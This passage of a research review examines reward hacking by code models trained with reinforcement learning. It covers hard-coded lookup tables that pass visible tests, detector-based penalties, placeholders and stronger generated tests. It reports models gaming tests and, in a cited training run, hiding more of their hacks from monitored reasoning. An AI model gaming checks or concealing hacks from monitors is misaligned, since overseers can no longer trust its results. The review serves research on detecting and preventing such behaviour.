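Without the self-report penalty, seven of the ten runs ended with a gap of more than 30 percentage points between the pass rate on the visible test and the pass rate on all the tests, two solved almost nothing, and one had a small gap. With the penalty, seven runs had a small gap, two had a large one, and one solved nothing. Jiang and colleagues count runs that solve nothing separately because they have no gap either. The one unpenalised run with a small gap passed the visible test on 8% of problems but did not pass all the tests on any problem.

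The length penalty may have encouraged hard-coding. With only one visible test, a program that returns a single stored answer is shorter than almost any algorithm. An extra 200 characters lowers the reward by only 0.006, but if all eight attempts at a problem pass, length is the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO magnifies that difference when it divides by the standard deviation. Every run included the length penalty, however, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed.

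As in the larger experiment, the penalised models may not have improved on their starting point, since the comparison is only between trained models.

### Which features should the penalty use?

Jiang and colleagues also replaced the main detector with simpler ones, including the two text-based detectors described earlier, which use 7 literal features and 22 features in total. All the runs below used correct tests and λ = 10. In each pair of figures, the first covers steps 20–120 and the second steps 140–240.

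| What the detector reads | Hard-coded share of passing programs | Honest passes, share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states during writing | 1.5%, then 0.5% | 30.8%, then 24.5% |
| Internal states after the self-report question | 3.9%, then 1.1% | 32.8%, then 29.3% |
| All 22 text features | 2.5%, then 1.2% | 34.8%, then 33.3% |
| 7 literal features | 10.5%, then 4.7% | 30.2%, then 32.4% |
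| Word counts | 4.7%, then 19.8% | 29.0%, then 14.6% |

The penalty based on seven features left about four times as much hard-coding as the one based on 22. The 15 additional features can't have helped directly, because they describe only changes to the test file, which was read-only here.

The difference may come from how the researchers fitted the two detectors. Their data included thousands of attempts in which the model edited the tests but wrote an ordinary-looking solution. The smaller detector has only literal features, so fitting it to these attempts raises its scores for ordinary solutions and makes honest and dishonest programs harder to separate. The larger detector also has features that capture the test edits. Consistent with this, honest programs in a sample from other training runs scored an average of 0.34 on the smaller detector and 0.14 on the larger one.

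Chance may also have played a part. The 95% interval for the 10.5% figure is 2.3% to 24.7%, which suggests that a few of the 12 runs accounted for most of the hard-coding.

In this setting, the 22-feature penalty is effectively a penalty on input-output overlap plus a few structural signs, such as literal `print` statements. It kept more honest passes than any other penalty in the table from step 140 to step 240, and its AUC for recognising hard-coded programs was still 0.98 at that stage. This is the most direct test of an overlap penalty in training, but Jiang and colleagues don't report hidden-test results for these runs, so the effect on generalisation is unknown.

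A detector's AUC before training doesn't guarantee that the detector will keep working, because the penalty changes the programs that the model writes. The purely lexical word-count penalty stopped working as the model adapted. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61% rarer, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

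### When honest programs pay the penalty

A detector can also drift in the other direction and give honest programs higher scores, as the first version of Jiang and colleagues' self-report detector did. In steps 61–120 at λ = 10, it penalised honest passing programs by 1.99 on average, twice the reward for passing, while the main detector penalised them by only 0.05.

Only 2.9% of the honest passing programs scored 0.5 or more, so a check of the detector's yes-or-no decisions would hardly have shown the problem. But the average score across all honest passing programs was about 0.2, which λ multiplied by ten to give an average penalty of about 2.

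Jiang and colleagues continued ten pairs of runs from step 120 to step 360. Under the self-report penalty, honest passes fell from 18.5% of attempts to 2.2% over those steps, as the model mostly stopped writing programs. With the main detector, they fell only from 24.3% to 21.8%, although one of the ten runs also ended with almost no programs.

The detector's training labels seem to have been part of the cause. In some attempts, the model had emptied the test file and written no solution, but the early labels counted these as honest because a length filter had kept them from the judge. A detector trained on such labels may treat an empty answer as safe. When Jiang and colleagues refitted the self-report detector on the completed labels, honest passes made up 26.2% of attempts in steps 260–360, compared with 6.2% for the earlier version.

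Another remedy is to charge nothing for low scores:

reward = R − λ × max(0, ψ − 0.5)

At λ = 10, the honest program with a score of 0.30 now keeps its full reward of 1, while the hard-coded one with a score of 0.90 gets −3. In steps 260–360, 17.1% of attempts in runs with this version of the self-report penalty were honest passes. However, 5.2% of passing programs were hard-coded, compared with 0.6% for the earlier version. Honest passes fell to 2.7% when the scores were rescaled within each group of eight attempts.

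### Other training studies

Most related work penalises other kinds of cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B in three settings, including a coding one where the model can overwrite the tests. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) uses a similar coding setting to compare penalties for detected cheating with other interventions. Overwriting a test leaves a visible change outside the solution, so catching it would be weak evidence that lookup tables can be caught too. Both papers also include a setting that rewards flattering answers to medical questions, which is even less like hard-coding.

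*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (2026) uses prompt KL regularisation, which penalises the trained model when the probabilities it assigns to each token of the prompt diverge from the original model's. The method does not score programs or restrict the model's answer. On three tasks where standard training led to cheating rates of up to 100%, it kept the rate below 3%, and true accuracy stayed the same or improved.

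Because the method has no detector, it can't mistake a legitimate program for a hard-coded one. The paper's analyses suggest that models learn to cheat largely through changes in how they represent the prompt. If that also holds for lookup tables, a developer could discourage lookup tables without detecting them.

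## Is it better to remove the chance to memorise than to penalise it?

A lookup table still passes the visible tests under a penalty, and it loses reward only if a detector recognises it. A developer can instead change the task or the tests so that stored answers earn nothing, even if no detector recognises them. Helff and colleagues' renaming check does this for lists of trains. Other methods hide a problem's values from the model until its program runs, or score each program on many inputs the model hasn't seen.

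In the earlier calculation, the model finds the rule in 5% of its attempts and writes a table in 30%. If the reward depends on new inputs, the tables fail and the average reward falls from 0.35 to 0.05. The average change, p × (r − r̄), is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the rule and 0.30 × (−0.05) = −0.015 for the table, so the rule becomes more likely relative to the table from the first training step.

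If the model never solves a problem, every attempt earns zero, including lookup tables, so training on that problem makes the model neither more nor less likely to write tables. A penalty with a large enough weight would make tables less likely, because a table would score lower than a failed attempt that doesn't use one.

The reward also has to be all or nothing. Suppose it were instead the share of tests passed, and a table stored the answers to 3 of 108 tests. The table would get a reward of only about 0.03, but if the other seven attempts in its group got zero, GRPO would still give it the full advantage of about 2.6, as it did for the weakly penalised table in the earlier example.

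### Supplying the values at run time

In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) studied programs for problems such as finding a meeting time that suits several calendars. The model is supposed to write a program that searches for the answer. Nobody shows it any expected outputs, but it often works out the answer in its *reasoning trace*, the text it writes before the program. It can then write a program that only prints that answer.

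Three models produced 2,000 generations on four kinds of problem. In about 85% of the reasoning traces, the model did some of the solving, which took up 24% of all reasoning tokens, but the programs seldom used the results. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 47 were hard-coded, and 40 of those were Python programs that GPT-OSS-120B wrote to plan meetings across a city. One stored four finished sentences, from "You start at Nob Hill at 9:00AM" to one about a meeting with Robert, and printed them.

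A script could check the answer in the trace for 45 of the 47 programs. The answer was right for 26, all of which passed the output check. It was wrong for the other 19, and none of them recovered. Programs that did their own search recovered from a wrong answer in the trace in 32% of 84 cases. So checking the output can't distinguish a stored answer from a computed one when the stored answer is right, but the difference matters when the stored answer is wrong.

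Amonkar and colleagues then tried to discourage solving in the trace. Two warnings, tested separately in the prompt, each cut the share of the trace spent on solving from 20% to between 14% and 15%. The warnings reduced printed answers much more. The number of meeting programs that GPT-OSS hard-coded fell from 40 to 0 with the first warning and to 1 with the second. Some of the memorising may have changed form, though. The number of programs that computed the times but followed a plan fixed in the trace rose from 11 to 15 with the first warning, but fell to 7 with the second.

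The stronger remedy was to replace the values with placeholders. The prompt lists Person2's meetings as "on Day1 during T3 to T2", and the model's program looks up T3 in a dictionary that exists only at run time. The prompt doesn't show whether T3 is 9:00 or 14:00, so the model can't work out a meeting time and store it in the program. It can still make some choices in advance, such as meeting Person2 first.

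With placeholders, the number of tokens used for solving fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem. Accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 5.9, so the method did not measurably reduce accuracy and may have raised it. The largest gain was for GPT-OSS on meeting planning in Python, from 66% to 82%. In 13 of the 28 problems it newly solved there, its earlier program had taken at least part of its answer from the reasoning trace. GPT-OSS's reasoning traces became 31% shorter, but Qwen3.8-27B's became 54% longer, apparently because it considered unusual values such as meetings that end at midnight.

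The 97% figure refers to solving in the trace rather than hard-coding. Placeholders rule out stored answers by design, but in the one setting where stored answers were common, the warnings had already removed nearly all of them.

These accuracy figures also don't measure generalisation. Each program is written for one problem and runs on one set of values, so a correct output shows only that the program got that one answer right. Placeholders would make generalisation fairly easy to test, since a tester could run the same program with different times in the dictionary and check each result.

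The method works only when a problem's values can be separated from its structure, and Amonkar and colleagues used it on only two of their four kinds of problem. In programming by example, the values are the only evidence for the rule. If the examples 2→5, 3→10 and 7→50 were replaced with A→B, C→D and E→F, no model could find n² + 1.

The nearest equivalent is to keep some pairs out of the prompt. A model shown only 2→5 and 3→10 can't store the answer for a held-out input of 7, so a dictionary of the visible pairs fails on it. But the model also has less evidence, and `5*n-5`, which the held-out pair would rule out, fits both visible pairs. Many ARC puzzles have only three pairs, so holding one back removes a third of the examples.

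Hiding the tests does less harm when a written description states the rule. Even then, tests often contain useful details. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that pass rates roughly doubled when models could see the tests. Seeing the tests also made the models fail some that they had otherwise passed, but the gains were much larger. A developer who hides the tests should therefore move any requirement that appears only in them into the description.

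### Three tests or a hundred?

The earlier figures on false passes come from Zhang's experiment on leaky tests, which was designed to find out whether better tests produce a better model. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, using five random seeds for each of two rewards. One reward used the original tests, about 3 per task. The other replaced these with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same.

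Zhang preregistered the main comparison, which used 292 held-out tasks scored with the larger kind of test set. The weak tests would count as harmless on average if the evidence ruled out a disadvantage of 1.5 percentage points or more.

The models trained on the stronger tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. Both groups improved on the original model by between 2 and 3 points on the MBPP tasks. During training, the weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward than the stronger ones. A developer who watched only the reward would have overestimated the progress of a model trained on the weak tests, but that model was hardly any worse than one trained on the stronger tests. The difference also stayed within the margin for two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B.

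This is surprising, because some of the training signal was bad. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false pass, so GRPO reinforced only false passes. Zhang's explanation is that training mostly selected mistakes the models already made. Untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs, and the share of reward going to false passes didn't grow. Runs of 800 steps on the two other models showed no growth either, although a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

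An overlap penalty would have had almost nothing to penalise in this experiment, since Zhang's false passes showed no signs of hard-coding. The stronger tests withheld reward from the wrong programs among them without requiring a diagnosis of the errors.

For the same reason, the small gap is weak evidence about models that hard-code heavily. In Jiang and colleagues' unpenalised runs, most passing programs were hard-coded, and stronger tests might have made a much larger difference there. Zhang's result is also limited to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short exercises and short training. With five seeds, the experiment could not reliably detect a real difference of, say, 1 point.

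The stronger tests also missed some errors. About 1.25% of the programs rewarded under them in the main runs failed the original tests, so requiring programs to pass both sets would have been safer.

Zhang also offers a way to find weak tests before training. The untrained model writes 16 programs per task, and a script calculates what share of the programs that pass the weak tests fail the strong ones. This share predicted quite well where false passes would later earn reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks where the share was above zero, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests for 18 tasks would remove about half of the false passes. The method requires the strong tests to exist already, so it is most useful for deciding which tests a person should review.

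### Generating stronger tests

According to *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), a useful set of tests has to accept the reference solution and expose plausible wrong ones. Plain random inputs often fail to expose the wrong ones. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, give the example of summing the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program that walks each path separately is fast on random trees, which are shallow, but far too slow on a tree that is one long chain, which a random generator would almost never produce.

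Their system, HardTestGen, has GPT-4o create inputs for programming-contest problems. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs directly, then writes programs that generate larger random ones. If the answers fall into categories such as yes and no, it writes a generator for each category. Finally, it describes flawed solutions and writes generators for inputs that should break them. Another generated program discards invalid inputs. The expected outputs come from correct programs written by people, and the system accepts them only if two such programs agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

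He and colleagues compared these tests with those in TACO, an existing collection of coding problems, treating verdicts from the original contest tests or websites as correct. The table shows averages across four difficulty levels.

| Author of the programs | Passing programs that are wrong, TACO → HardTestGen | Correct programs rejected, TACO → HardTestGen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 39% → 21% | 21% → 8% |
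| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 30% → 18% | 21% → 5% |
| GPT-4o | 12% → 7% | 25% → 4% |
| People | 19% → 21% | 19% → 7% |

The new tests roughly halved the share of false passes for the 7B model's programs but slightly raised it for people's programs. Speed explains part of the difference. About 30% of the models' wrong programs failed by running out of time, compared with 15% of people's, and HardTestGen's large inputs are good at catching slow programs.

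The share of passing programs that were wrong depended heavily on the kind of test input. With only the inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, it was 58% for the 7B model. Adding the generated random inputs reduced it to 35%, and adding the inputs designed to break flawed solutions reduced it to 21%. On the hardest problems, 44% of passing programs were still wrong with all the tests.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, go further and write tests against particular programs. A language model agent reads a submission that is known to be wrong but passes the existing tests. It runs small experiments on the code, then writes an input meant to make the code fail. The input counts only if it is valid and a trusted solution handles it correctly. With DeepSeek V3.2, the agent made 65% of the submissions fail, compared with 24% when the model's reasoning was switched off.

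Adding these inputs to an already improved set of contest tests raised the share of wrong programs rejected from 85.7% to 96.3% on ordinary problems, and from 84.0% to 96.1% on problems with several valid answers. The share of correct programs accepted fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. However, the agent targets known mistakes, so new wrong programs may pass more often.

For newly written programs, the stricter tests lowered the measured success rate of DeepSeek V3.2 from 83.3% to 81.6%, and that of Qwen3-32B without reasoning from 51.0% to 47.5%. About 2% and 7% of the programs that passed the older tests, respectively, were therefore incorrect.

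### Do stronger tests train better models?

Both groups trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, once with weaker tests and once with stronger ones, and evaluated it on contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The table combines the separate figures that Shi and colleagues report for easy, medium and hard problems.

| Measure | Before training | Weaker tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardTestGen, solved in one attempt | 38.5% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
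| HardTestGen, solved within ten attempts | 56.2% | 57.1% | 64.8% |
| CodeHacker, solved in one attempt | 42.5% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CodeHacker, solved within five attempts | 53.3% | 54.7% | 56.8% |

The stronger tests did better on every measure, but the samples are small. The largest difference in the table by He and colleagues is 68 problems solved within ten attempts against 60, out of 105. In the single-attempt comparison by Shi and colleagues, the counts are 134 and 126 out of 287, a difference of about 3 points. That is roughly the margin of error in the earlier example, which used about 300 problems.

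The gains are larger than in Zhang's experiment, perhaps because the weaker tests there had fewer serious errors. Only about 4% of the programs they rewarded were verified as wrong. TACO's tests accepted many more wrong programs in the comparison above and also rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. Some of HardTestGen's advantage in training may therefore come from rewarding correct programs that TACO's tests rejected.

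He and colleagues also used their tests as a filter for fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on its own solutions. Fine-tuning lowered the model's single-attempt accuracy from 38.5% in all three cases, but the drop was smallest with solutions that passed the tests. Accuracy fell to 36.0% with those, 34.0% with solutions that failed and 32.8% with solutions picked at random. Fine-tuning on the passing solutions did raise success within ten attempts, to 60.0%.

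Neither group reports how many of the false passes were hard-coded or compares stronger tests with a penalty. The training results support using better tests in general, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from removing lookup tables.

### When there is no reference solution

Both systems need a correct program to supply the expected outputs. One is often easy to find for contest problems, since people have already solved them, but He and colleagues had to drop the 32% of their collected problems that had none.

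A language model can sometimes write a substitute for a trusted solution. In ALGO, an earlier method described by He and colleagues, the model writes a slow brute-force program, and that program's outputs are treated as the correct answers. In one example, the program was practical only for strings of up to ten letters, but it judged submissions perfectly. Another method, AceCoder, has the model write inputs and outputs together. For a problem that allows 100,000 dishes of each type, its tests had no more than five of each, so a program that was too slow passed.

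*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) uses no expected outputs. The model generates varied inputs from the problem statement, and the method compares candidate programs by their outputs on those inputs. Agreement between programs is weaker evidence than a match with a correct answer, since lookup tables that all return 0 for inputs they don't contain also agree with one another.

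A reference solution doesn't remove every difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) warns that generated inputs can break unstated constraints, take too long to run, or reveal that a supposedly correct solution was wrong. It therefore adds a step to decide which tests, solutions and problems to keep. Shi and colleagues found similar faults in existing tests. One problem allows values from 0 to 29, but the program that checked its inputs rejected 0, so no valid test could cover that case. Their agent repairs most such faults itself and needs human help on fewer than 5% of problems.

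### Comparing the options

| Option | What it stops | What it misses | Correct program needed? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on overlap | Stored answers in plain view | Disguised tables, honest mistakes | No | Choosing the weight, penalising some honest programs |
| Warning in the prompt | Some hard-coding | Models that ignore it | No | Almost none |
| Renaming objects | Lists of names | Wrong rules, tables of descriptions | No | A second run of each answer |
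| Values at run time | Stored answers | Wrong rules, choices among placeholders | No | Rewriting each task |
| Generated tests | Tables, many wrong rules, slow programs | Mistakes on inputs that nobody generated | Usually | About $0.23 per problem, 5 seconds of computing per program |
| Tests aimed at wrong programs | The same, plus rarer mistakes | New kinds of mistake | Yes | Running an agent, occasional expert help |

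Based on figures from He and colleagues, generating tests for all 26,600 problems in their collection would cost about $6,000, at an average of 39 tests per problem. That is small compared with the cost of training a large model.

If a correct program is available, stronger tests are probably the better first choice. They catch plain tables, disguised ones such as `b2`, and many programs like the prime test, which no overlap penalty can detect. The correct program can also label fresh inputs at every training step, so there is no fixed set of answers to store. Developers can then add a penalty for problems the model never solves, where better tests alone don't reward an honest attempt more than a lookup table.

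The choice is harder for ARC puzzles and other tasks defined only by a few examples. There is no correct program to label new inputs, the values can't be hidden, and each pair held back makes the rule harder to find. A penalty on stored grids leaves every pair available, but it can't rule out a wrong rule that fits them all.
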